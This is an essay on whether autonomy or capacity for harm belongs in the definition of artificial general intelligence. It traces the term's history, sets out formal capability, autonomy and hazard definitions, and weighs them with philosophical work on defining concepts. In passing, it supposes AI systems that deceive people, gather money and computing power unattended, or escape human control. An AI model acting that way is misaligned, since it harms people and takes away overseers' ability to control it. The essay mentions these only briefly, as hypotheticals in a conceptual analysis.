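# Should risk-relevant properties be part of the definition of artificial general intelligence?

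## What "artificial general intelligence" has meant, and three ways to define it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as people can. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, meaning programs for a single job such as playing chess or recognising faces. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, but neither the companies nor the researchers who study it agree on what it is.

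Most definitions of AGI are based only on what a system can do. Some also depend on whether the system acts on its own, and some people use the term for the point at which AI becomes dangerous. People disagree about whether autonomy and danger belong in the definition or should be assessed separately, after deciding whether a system is AGI.

### Where the term came from

The idea of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. In 1964 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In the same passage, which jefftk (2026) quotes at length in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good predicted that such a machine would design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it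 was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. His definition doesn't include that condition, so a machine that nobody could control would still be ultraintelligent in his sense.

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology and only partly about AI. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories, or military production run entirely by advanced AI, would make a standoff between equal powers unstable, because whichever side started its build-up first would gain an advantage. By AGI he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human thinking in almost any part of industry or war, from managing a mine to planning a battle. He added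 that such systems need not be conscious.

The man who first used the term was worried about a world war, but his definition does not mention harm. An AGI running a mine in a world without armies would also meet it. The danger in his paper comes from what rival states would do with these systems, and he did not require the systems to have aims of their own. One of his fears was an obedient war machine that leaders could order into action "without delay or resistance".

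Few AI researchers noticed. The term reached them by another route, which Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, describes. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. (Other accounts put Legg and Goertzel's first use of the term in 2001.)

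*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) came out at the very end of 2006. In its preface, Goertzel and Pennachin "christen" a previously unnamed body of work, which they distinguish from ordinary AI research by its aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. The name then helped bring researchers together. Goertzel helped to organise a first workshop in 2006 and a yearly conference from 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he said that plenty of researchers already had such ambitions but kept quiet to protect their reputations, and that one of his own main goals was to attract money and collaborators. The conferences took no side on how to build AGI. A loose term works well for gathering people together, but less well for deciding whether a particular system qualifies.

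Even within this small group, the meaning varied, including between two chapters that Goertzel co-wrote. The book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Pennachin and Goertzel), describes a program that can solve many kinds of complex problem "and that controls itself autonomously", with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. Five years later, the opening chapter of another volume, *Introduction* (Wang and Goertzel), describes intelligence as "a general-purpose capability" not restricted to any narrow set of problems, and does not mention self-control in that description.

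Companies began using the term around 2010, the year Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a talk in San Francisco that August, Hassabis began to say what he hoped to build, paused, and then said "AGI", according to an article on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems" and measured them by economically valuable work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Hanna and Bender (2025) cite this in *The Myth of AGI* as a sign that the term means whatever suits the people selling it. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and ties that idea to risk, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu.

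Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a steady narrowing of the term, from any task a human can do, including physical ones, to tasks a human can do at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones among those. The last step matches the historical record, but the starting point fits less well, since Legg and Goertzel were already talking about cognitive tasks in the early 2000s. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser finds that the term has drifted in the other direction, with many people now using it to mean something far beyond human ability, which the early researchers would have called superintelligence.

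*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an "illusion of consensus", in which people hear a familiar word and assume that they share a goal. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offered a definition or a test when they said in September 2026 that AGI was here.

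### Three kinds of definition

In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine earlier definitions and proposed grading systems on two parts of capability, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the breadth of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A pocket calculator has superhuman performance but almost no generality. Early chatbots could attempt nearly any task but did few of them well.

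The disputed definitions can then be written as conditions on a system, *x*, given a broad set of cognitive tasks and a chosen standard, such as the median skilled adult.

- *G(x)* is the share of those tasks on which *x* meets the standard.
- *A(x)* is how long, and with how little human direction, *x* is able to pursue a goal.
- *H(x)* is the severity of the harm *x* is able to cause, including harm it could do by escaping human control.

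The small letters *g*, *a* and *h* stand for thresholds that someone has to pick.

- **Capability definition:** *x* is AGI if *G(x) ≥ g*.
- **Autonomy definition:** *x* is AGI if *G(x) ≥ g* and *A(x) ≥ a*.
- **Hazard definition:** *x* is AGI if *G(x) ≥ g* and *H(x) ≥ h*. A more radical version drops capability and asks only that *H(x) ≥ h*.

These quantities have no agreed scales, so the symbols only show how the definitions are built. Even *g* is unsettled. For the level they call "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues require the performance of a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but they hesitate to say what percentage of tasks that means. They suspect it should be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too.

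Gubrud's wording is close to a capability definition but also includes a comparison to the brain. The 2007 chapter by Pennachin and Goertzel and the OpenAI charter both add autonomy. The hazard definition is harder to find in writing and appears more often in how people talk about AGI. Morris and colleagues observe that some people treat AGI as the point where extreme risks begin, because they expect such systems to be able to deceive people, accumulate resources or improve themselves. People who use the term this way will tend to say that a very capable but apparently harmless system is not AGI yet.

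*A(x)* measures what a system is able to do unattended, regardless of what its owners permit. Under the autonomy definition as written here, a system able to work alone for a month would still count if its owners checked on it every hour. Morris and colleagues, who keep autonomy out of their definition of AGI, use "autonomy" to mean the way people choose to work with a system. They note that a company could build an AGI and decide not to let it run by itself.

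### Hazard and risk

The *H* above stands for hazard, which is a capacity to cause harm. Risk is how likely and how severe the harm is, given who is exposed and what defences they have. The difference matters here, although people often use the two words interchangeably.

A program that can only break into hospital computer systems poses little risk on a disconnected machine in a locked laboratory. If a criminal gang gets a copy, and hospitals have not fixed the flaws it exploits, the risk is very high. The program and its hazard are the same in both cases. Morris and colleagues come close to this distinction between hazard and risk when they write that capabilities "provide prerequisites for AI risks", while the interface, task, setting and user also strongly affect the risk.

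This is why the third kind of definition refers to hazard rather than risk. If AGI meant a system that poses a high risk, a system could stop being AGI because hospitals had updated their software, and become AGI again because somebody had left a laboratory door open, even though the system itself had not changed. This would also conflict with a principle that Morris and colleagues defend, that a definition should depend on what a system has the potential to do and not on its deployment.

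Hazard still depends partly on the surrounding world. If no hospital had the kind of flaws the program exploits, it would have no capacity for harm. A usable definition of hazard therefore has to specify the background conditions for assessing that capacity, much as a fire rating applies to materials in ordinary air.

### Three imagined systems

Three test cases make the differences easier to see.

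System A answers questions at expert level in nearly every field. It acts only when asked, stops once it has answered, and cannot carry a project forward on its own.

System B is narrow. It has one dangerous skill and is useless for anything else. The hospital program would do as an example.

System C is an agent, meaning software that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It runs unattended for weeks while gathering resources such as money, accounts and computing power. It can attempt many kinds of task but is mediocre at them, and falls short of the threshold *g*.

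| Definition | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Autonomy (with capability) | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Hazard with capability | AGI only if its answers could lead to severe harm | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Hazard alone | AGI only if its answers could lead to severe harm | AGI | AGI if it could escape human control or do severe harm |

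The entries for System A under hazard are conditional because we cannot tell from the definition whether the system has dangerous knowledge. An expert in every field presumably knows some chemistry that would be useful to a poisoner. Its developers may have removed that knowledge, or it may be impossible to build so broad an expert without it.

The table shows that if *g* stays fixed, adding a second test can exclude systems but never bring in new ones, because any system that passes both tests has already passed the capability test. The term's extension, the set of things to which it applies, stays the same only if every system above *g* is also above the added threshold, *a* or *h*. If general capability always came with danger, the capability definition and the joint hazard definition would cover the same systems, and the disagreement between them would be about wording. If a harmless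 System A is possible, the two definitions have different extensions.

Requiring danger as well as capability means fewer systems count as AGI. This may work against people worried about AI who want the definition to include danger as a warning. The maker of a harmless System A could truthfully say it had not built AGI, even though the system might put a great many people out of work. Systems B and C would still not count, however dangerous they are, because they don't meet the capability requirement.

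Defining AGI by hazard alone does include System B, and System C too if it is dangerous enough. But a dangerous program with a single skill would then count as artificial *general* intelligence, while a harmless expert in everything would not. This definition is neither stricter nor looser than the capability definition, since each includes systems that the other excludes.

All of this holds only if the capability threshold stays fixed. A definition that adds a hazard condition but lowers *g* could include more systems than before. The scale in Morris and colleagues has a level called "Emerging AGI" for broad systems that match or slightly exceed an unskilled human. If that level were enough, System C might well count as AGI under both the capability and the autonomy definitions. Two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI may therefore be using different conditions, or the same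 conditions with different thresholds.

The choice of definition can determine when legal duties tied to AGI begin. It can also affect which systems and dangers safety researchers focus on and how the public understands news that AGI has or has not arrived.

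## How philosophers judge a proposed definition

Philosophers have developed ways of judging proposed definitions, as part of what they call conceptual engineering. Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, divide this work into assessing existing concepts, proposing improvements, and trying to bring those improvements into use. Someone who finds a fault in a concept can keep the concept as it is, improve it, replace it for certain purposes, or abandon it. Anthropic's preference for "powerful AI" over "AGI" is a small example of replacement.

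Herman Cappelen, one of the three editors, argues that any word could have had many slightly different meanings, and that we have no good reason to think its current meaning is the best one. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had partly defended ordinary usage, arguing that a distinction that has worked well in daily life for generations probably marks something real. That argument gives little reason to keep the current meaning of "AGI", a term only a few decades old.

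### Carnap and the fish

The best-known method comes from the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap, who set it out most fully in 1950. He called it explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2016) describes two steps. The first is to clarify the old concept informally, by separating the senses of the word and giving clear cases of what it does and does not cover. The second is to introduce the new concept by giving explicit rules for its use, stated in the terms of the theory in which it will be used.

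Carnap judged the result by four criteria, each a matter of degree.

- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although considerable differences are acceptable.
- **Exactness:** the new concept has explicit rules and is less vague than the old one.
- **Fruitfulness:** the new concept appears in many general statements, such as scientific laws.
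- **Simplicity:** the definition is simple, and so are the laws that use it. Carnap gave this the least weight and used it mainly to choose between candidates that did about equally well on the rest.

One of Carnap's examples was "fish". The everyday concept once included whales, and it suited fishmongers well. Biologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis*. Brun simplifies its definition to a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which, taken literally, would include sea turtles. Whales had been clear cases of fish, not borderline ones, so excluding them made the new concept less similar to the everyday one. Biologists accepted this because the new concept was more fruitful, since they could make many more general statements about the group without whales in it.

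Brun points out that *piscis* would be an improvement on "fish" even if it were just as vague, because its value comes from where it draws the line, not how sharply. He therefore weakens the exactness criterion and asks only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old one. This matters for AGI because a definition can be very exact and still useless. "Scores above 90% on this test" is exact, but a researcher may learn little else about a system from knowing that it passes.

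Brun argues that a new concept's similarity to the old one depends on whether it can serve the old one's purposes in the contexts that concern us, not on how many cases the two agree about. A definition of AGI could agree with ordinary usage about every chess program and pocket calculator ever made, and still fail if it gave strange results for the few systems people are arguing about.

Carnap saw nothing wrong with fish markets keeping the old concept of fish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on him, notes that several explications of one concept can exist side by side for different purposes, and that none of them is the "correct" one. On this view, we can ask which definition of AGI is better for a given purpose, but not which one is true.

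Pei Wang, an AI researcher who has worked with Goertzel, applied Carnap's criteria to "artificial intelligence" in a 2019 article. He found that researchers used the term for different aims, such as copying the structure of the brain, imitating human behaviour, solving hard problems, or finding general principles of thought. Defining intelligence by the problems a system can solve stays close to how people talk, but Wang thought it gave researchers no common theory, since a program that plays chess and a program that diagnoses illness may work in different ways. He instead defined intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

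By that definition, a chess program that beats every human but never learns anything has no intelligence. Many people would find this strange, so Wang gives up some similarity in the hope of gaining fruitfulness, much as the biologists did. The biologists' choice has proved fruitful for centuries, but it is not yet clear whether his will. Someone who cared more about ordinary usage could apply the same four criteria and reject his definition, because Carnap never said how to weigh the criteria against each other.

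### Changing the subject

Peter Strawson, a British philosopher who studied ordinary language, made the most famous objection to Carnap in 1963. He argued that giving a scientific concept to someone puzzled by an everyday one changes the subject instead of solving the problem. He compared it to "offering a text-book on physiology" to a person who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

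Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, describes a plate that feels warm to one person and cold to another, though neither seems to be mistaken. Is the plate really warm? If we replace "warm" with temperature, as a thermometer measures it, the puzzle disappears, since two people who disagree about a thermometer reading can't both be right. But we have only stopped asking the original question, and we still don't know why it was puzzling.

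Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices of tissue uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses him of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher later pointed out that this comparison is weak because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson was thinking of people whose problem is about the everyday concept itself. Pinder agrees with Maher, but he thinks the comparison does show that explication is harmless when the inquirer isn't trying to understand the old concept.

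Brun similarly concludes that whether a revised definition goes too far depends on what people need the concept for. In Brun's example, a biological definition of "berry" can exclude strawberries and blackberries and include bananas and aubergines. Another botanist would accept this definition, but a cook who asked for berries and received an aubergine would rightly say that the botanist had changed the subject.

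Cappelen gives a different reply, arguing that a topic can survive modest changes in meaning. Two people may both say "Jill is smart" while using slightly different standards of smartness, and we still report that they said the same thing. In the same way, people before and after a revision of "family" can all be talking about families. This seems right for small changes, but it doesn't show when a change becomes too large.

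Raising the threshold *g* from 90% of tasks to 95% would surely leave the topic unchanged. Dropping generality altogether, as the definition by hazard alone does, looks much more like the aubergine example. If System B counted as AGI, someone wondering when machines would match human intelligence would get an answer to a different question.

### What the concept is for

Carnap was mainly interested in concepts for science. Sally Haslanger's *Gender and Race* (2000) applies a similar approach to social and political aims. She separates three ways of taking a question such as "What is gender?" A conceptual inquiry spells out what people mean by the word. A descriptive inquiry examines the things people apply the word to and tries to find what natural or social kind they have been picking out. Her own approach, which she first called analytical and later ameliorative, asks why we want the concept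 and then which concept would serve that purpose best. The answer is partly, in her words, "up to us to decide".

Haslanger wanted to fight injustice, so she defined gender by social position, with men as the dominant class and women as the subordinate one. Critics objected that, by this definition, no woman could be free of subordination. Haslanger accepted this, and wrote that feminism should look forward to a day when there are no more women in her sense, though there would still be females.

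A hazard definition of AGI has the same structure, because it makes a harmless AGI impossible by definition. This may suit someone who wants the term to serve as a warning, but it is awkward for a researcher who wants to find out whether highly capable systems are dangerous, since a study of "AGI" would then include only dangerous ones.

Haslanger also asks when someone with a new concept may keep the old word for it. Her first condition is that the word's central functions stay the same, so that it still helps to organise or explain the things people used it to talk about. Her second is that the change is politically acceptable, which depends on the goals it serves and on its effects, including unintended ones.

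The choice of word matters because words have effects on people beyond their meaning. Cappelen attributes 80 to 90% of the Coca-Cola company's value to its ownership of the name, although the drink would taste the same under any other. Similarly, many campaigners for same-sex marriage would have rejected an invented word in place of "marriage", even if it carried the same legal rights. The term "AGI" attracts investment and frightens people. Anyone who gives it a new meaning can use both effects, so people have a reason to compete over the definition even when they agree on the facts.

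### Values in the concept and in the threshold

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Calling an act "cruel", for example, describes the act and condemns it. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is a thick concept, because anyone who calls behaviour intelligent is partly judging that it is good behaviour of its kind. They argue that the concept of AGI inherits this feature.

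Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support the claim by pointing out the choices in existing definitions. By focusing on economically valuable work, OpenAI assumes that other work counts for less. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, and so rank mental tasks above physical ones. Most tests examine one system working alone, although much of human intelligence is the work of groups. Many researchers treat intelligence as skill at reaching whatever goals a system has, which leaves out the ability to judge whether those goals are worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to make such choices openly and to let more people take part, but do not regard the choices themselves as mistakes.

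Philosophers also question whether one definition can serve every purpose. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best language for measuring progress may not be the best for assessing risk. Even for risk alone, the choice of definition would depend on whether the worst danger is human extinction or the harm that AI systems are already doing.

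The examples are good evidence that nobody can define AGI without deciding what is worth measuring. Once someone has chosen the tasks and the standard, though, whether a system meets them is a matter of fact, just as a blood pressure reading is a fact even though doctors take it because they value health. Values can also influence which tasks we choose without any mention of harm, so the examples don't show that danger belongs in the definition.

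A second argument about values, called the argument from inductive risk, concerns mistakes. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to earlier stages of research, using studies of the chemical dioxin. Pathologists looking at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer raises the risk of regulating dioxin too strictly but lowers the risk of leaving people exposed to it.

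A little arithmetic shows how the costs affect the decision. Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that a system meets some definition of AGI. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real case, and assume that correct answers cost nothing. Declaring the system AGI has an expected cost of *(1 − p)F*, and declining to do so has an expected cost of *pM*. It is better to declare when *pM > (1 − p)F*, which is the same as

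*p > F / (F + M)*.

If failing to declare AGI when it exists is as bad as declaring it when it doesn't, we should declare it whenever its probability is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 10%, even though the evidence is the same.

This formula concerns how much evidence to demand, not how to define a term, but people who choose a threshold such as *g* face a similar problem. If reaching *g* triggers legal duties, a low *g* will impose them on some harmless systems and a high *g* will exempt some dangerous ones. The harm from those errors is a good reason to choose one threshold over another, much as doctors revising the definition of sepsis chose a cut-off with deaths in mind. A definition with a threshold chosen this way can still refer to capability alone.

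Another American philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This suggestion is attractive for AGI because an evaluator could publish a system's score and leave the cut-off to a legislature, which has more authority to make the value judgment. Someone must still make that judgment, because applying a law or contract that refers to AGI requires deciding whether a system qualifies.

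### Banning the word

People who disagree about whether a system is AGI sometimes agree about everything else. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. One of his examples is the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who knows that whales have lungs and warm blood but insists that they are fish. The narrator and the biologist Linnaeus, who denied that whales are fish, need not disagree about any fact concerning whales.

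David Chalmers tests whether a dispute is merely verbal by banning the disputed word. The two sides have to restate their disagreement without that word or any close substitute. If they find nothing left to disagree about, the dispute was verbal. Otherwise, the restatement shows them what they disagree about. Sometimes it depends on another troublesome word, and they have to ban that one too.

Suppose two people disagree about whether System A, the expert question-answerer, is AGI. If they stop using the word, they may find that they agree about how well it answers questions, how little it does unasked and what harm its answers could lead to. In that case they disagree only about how to use the word. But one of them may believe that any expert in everything must know how to make poisons, while the other thinks System A's developers could remove that knowledge. This disagreement would remain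 without the word, and experiments could help to settle it. They may also still disagree about whether the company that built System A should have to report to a regulator, which experiments on System A could not settle alone.

Chalmers thinks that some verbal disputes matter. Someone's freedom can depend on the meaning of "murder", and the meaning of a single word can determine what a promise or contract requires. Calling an act "torture" or "terrorism" strongly condemns it, so it matters which acts people describe that way. "AGI" has appeared in contracts and also carries strong associations, so some arguments about the word would be worth having even between people who agreed on all the facts about every machine.

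### What the vote on Pluto settled

Cappelen doubts that someone who found an excellent definition of AGI could make the word mean that. Many philosophers think a word's meaning depends partly on its history, on complicated patterns of use across a whole community and on the judgments of experts, as well as on what is in a speaker's head, and no speaker controls all of these. Cappelen describes the process as messy and largely incomprehensible, though he thinks people should keep trying to improve their concepts.

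Astronomers came close to testing this when they defined "planet". By 2005 they had found many icy and rocky bodies with orbits and sizes similar to Pluto's, including Eris, which is more massive than Pluto. "Planet" had no agreed definition, so nobody could say whether Eris was the tenth. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union, which approves the official names of objects in space, met in Prague, and the members present voted to define a planet in our solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto and Eris fail the last condition, so the union put both into a new category of dwarf planets.

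Only 424 members voted, less than a twentieth of the membership, but the vote gave the union one official list of eight planets, and textbooks and museums mostly followed it. The definition is a fairly typical explication. It keeps eight of the nine familiar planets and replaces an undefined word with stated conditions, although "cleared the neighbourhood" left much open to dispute.

The vote could not change Pluto itself, and it didn't show that having a clear orbit is the most important thing about such a body. Many planetary scientists, who are more interested in geology than in orbits, still define planets by their roundness and call Pluto a planet. The vote didn't bind the public, and in 2007 New Mexico's House of Representatives declared Pluto a planet whenever it passes over the state.

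This suggests that Cappelen is right about words in general use, but that meaning is easier to control in a limited setting. An organisation can decide what a word means in its own catalogue, and two companies can define "AGI" in a contract. Getting everyone else to adopt a definition is much harder. The astronomers had a recognised authority for naming things, but no organisation has that standing over "AGI", and the companies with the most influence over the word also have a financial interest in what it means.

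### Five tests

These arguments yield five tests for a definition of AGI.

| Test | What to ask about the definition |
|---|---|
| Likeness to existing use | Can people use it for what they already use "AGI" to talk about, especially in the cases that matter most? |
| Exactness | Would two careful assessors usually agree on whether a given system meets it? |
| Fruitfulness for inquiry | If researchers know that a system meets it, can they predict or explain much else about the system? |
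| Fitness for practical purpose | Does it sort systems well for a particular job, such as starting legal duties, given the cost of each kind of mistake? |
| Chance of adoption | Are the people who need to use it likely to do so? |

The criteria of likeness, exactness and fruitfulness come from Carnap. His fourth criterion, simplicity, has no row of its own because he treated it as little more than a tie-breaker, and because its main benefit here is to make a definition more likely to be adopted. Fitness for practical purpose comes from Haslanger and from the argument about inductive risk. Adoption is worth testing separately because it is hard to control what a term means.

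A definition can do well on one test and badly on another. Requiring a system to work for a month without human help might be quite exact, since assessors could agree on the tasks and measure the time. But it would be of little use to a legislator worried about System A advising poisoners, because System A never works unattended. Chalmers's ban on the word is useful before any of the five tests because it can reveal that two people disagree about what a machine can do, in which case they need evidence about the machine before they need a better definition.

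## The case for defining AGI by capability alone

Defining AGI by capability alone lets people decide whether a system qualifies without knowing whether it is dangerous, which supporters see as the definition's main advantage. They can test what a system can do before anyone releases it. They can then investigate whether AGI is dangerous, because danger isn't part of the definition.

Morris and colleagues use jobs to illustrate the point about testing. A developer can find out in a laboratory whether a system is able to do the jobs of a certain share of workers. If AGI were instead defined as a system that has replaced those workers, nobody could say whether it existed until companies had put it to work, and legal or social obstacles could delay that for years.

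This is a strong objection to defining AGI by risk or by harm already done. It is a weaker objection to the hazard definition, because a hazard is also something a system is able to do. Morris and colleagues themselves suggest testing dangerous skills on sealed-off computers. Evaluators would still have to make assumptions about the outside world, such as how many hospitals have fixed a particular flaw, which they would not have to do for a mathematics test. Capability is therefore easier to test than hazard, though perhaps not by much.

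A stronger argument is that defining AGI by capability alone keeps open the question of how many AGI systems are dangerous. Suppose evaluators examine forty systems that meet a capability threshold and find that thirty of them, or 75%, could do severe harm. If developers then get better at removing dangerous knowledge, and only ten of the next forty could do severe harm, the share falls to 25%. If the definition also required that a system be able to do severe harm, the share would be 100% both times. Researchers could still report the improvement by referring to "highly capable systems", but the term "AGI" would be less useful to them because they would have to avoid it when stating their main finding.

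Morris and colleagues expect more capable systems to bring new dangers, such as mass job losses, and to make other dangers, such as harm from botched tasks, less likely. They also think the order in which a system gains its skills could matter, since expert chemistry without good ethical reasoning may be a dangerous combination. To test these 2023 predictions, researchers need a measure of capability that doesn't already depend on how dangerous a system is.

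### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most exact account of general capability comes from Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and define each part mathematically.

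An environment here is anything an agent can interact with in turns. Each turn, the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and replies with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best plan is to guess one head every time. A cleverer player keeps count and changes the guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

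For an agent *π* in an environment *μ*, let *V(π, μ)* be the total reward the agent can expect to collect. Legg and Hutter consider only environments where this total can never exceed 1. There are infinitely many of them, so a simple average won't work, and they give simpler environments more weight. Let *K(μ)* be the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The agent's universal intelligence is then

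*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)*,

where the sum runs over every such environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of description halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated formula also produces those four numbers and then gives 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want agents to do better on average if they expect simple patterns.

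Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complicated environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and repeats it nine times out of ten, scores higher because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. This ranking seems right for a measure of *general* intelligence.

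The formula does not include any measure of harm. An environment that rewards an agent for poisoning a reservoir has the same weight as an equally simple one that rewards it for cleaning the reservoir.

Agency plays a part in Legg and Hutter's definition. They accept that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without an objective, but they argue that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would make no practical difference. They therefore score agents on how well they pursue reward. Some environments also require planning. In one, an agent at a playground slide can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times the reward that resting would have given on that turn. An agent that looks only one turn ahead never climbs, so it misses the larger reward.

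System A, the expert question-answerer, would earn a lot of reward in environments made up of questions and answers, but it would do badly where an agent has to try things over many turns to learn what earns reward. Nobody gives the agent directions partway through, so one with a very high score could presumably carry out a long task unaided, which is much of what the autonomy definition requires. But the reward comes from outside, and an agent can score well without choosing its own goals or starting anything unasked.

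The formula is hard to use on a real system because no program can calculate *K* exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that the score is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach it with more and more work, so turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, other weights would be just as reasonable, and using them could reverse the ranking of two agents.

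Legg and Hutter co-wrote a more recent Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which treats the formula as a theoretical ideal and states that its use of the score "is not literal". For AGI itself, the report uses a rougher standard, median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

### Six principles and a grid

That standard comes from *Levels of AGI*, the framework in which Morris and colleagues grade systems by performance and generality. They drew six principles from the nine earlier definitions they compared:

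1. Judge a system by what it can do and not by how it does it. It need not think as people do, or be conscious.
2. Look at both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but don't require physical tasks.
4. Judge what a system has the potential to do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score than the usual AI tests.
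6. Describe several levels on the way to AGI and beyond, instead of a single finishing line.

The second principle was partly a reply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGI. They regarded generality as the key property, and chatbots could discuss a huge range of subjects in several languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but objected that a program that attempts mathematics and often gets it wrong doesn't perform well enough. Their grid accommodates both views by placing those chatbots at the lowest level of AGI.

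| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow example | General example in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online services that pass small tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
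| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system's level depends on the standard it reaches on *most* tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't raise it. To be Competent at writing English, a system must match the median person who is fluent and literate in English, not the median of the whole population.

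Morris and colleagues leave danger out of their definition of AGI, but they lean towards testing for skills such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry. They acknowledge that including these skills is controversial, but lean that way because most of them also have good uses. They also want to test whether a system knows when to ask for help, a skill that makes a system safer. A capability definition can therefore include risk-relevant properties, provided they are things that capable people can do. Biochemistry would count because biochemists do it, though a system that knew none could still qualify by doing well on nearly everything else.

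The grid can't classify a system by itself, because Morris and colleagues did not supply the tasks. They thought choosing the tasks was too complex for one group of researchers and needed a wider range of views. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does supply tasks. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different tests vary together. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

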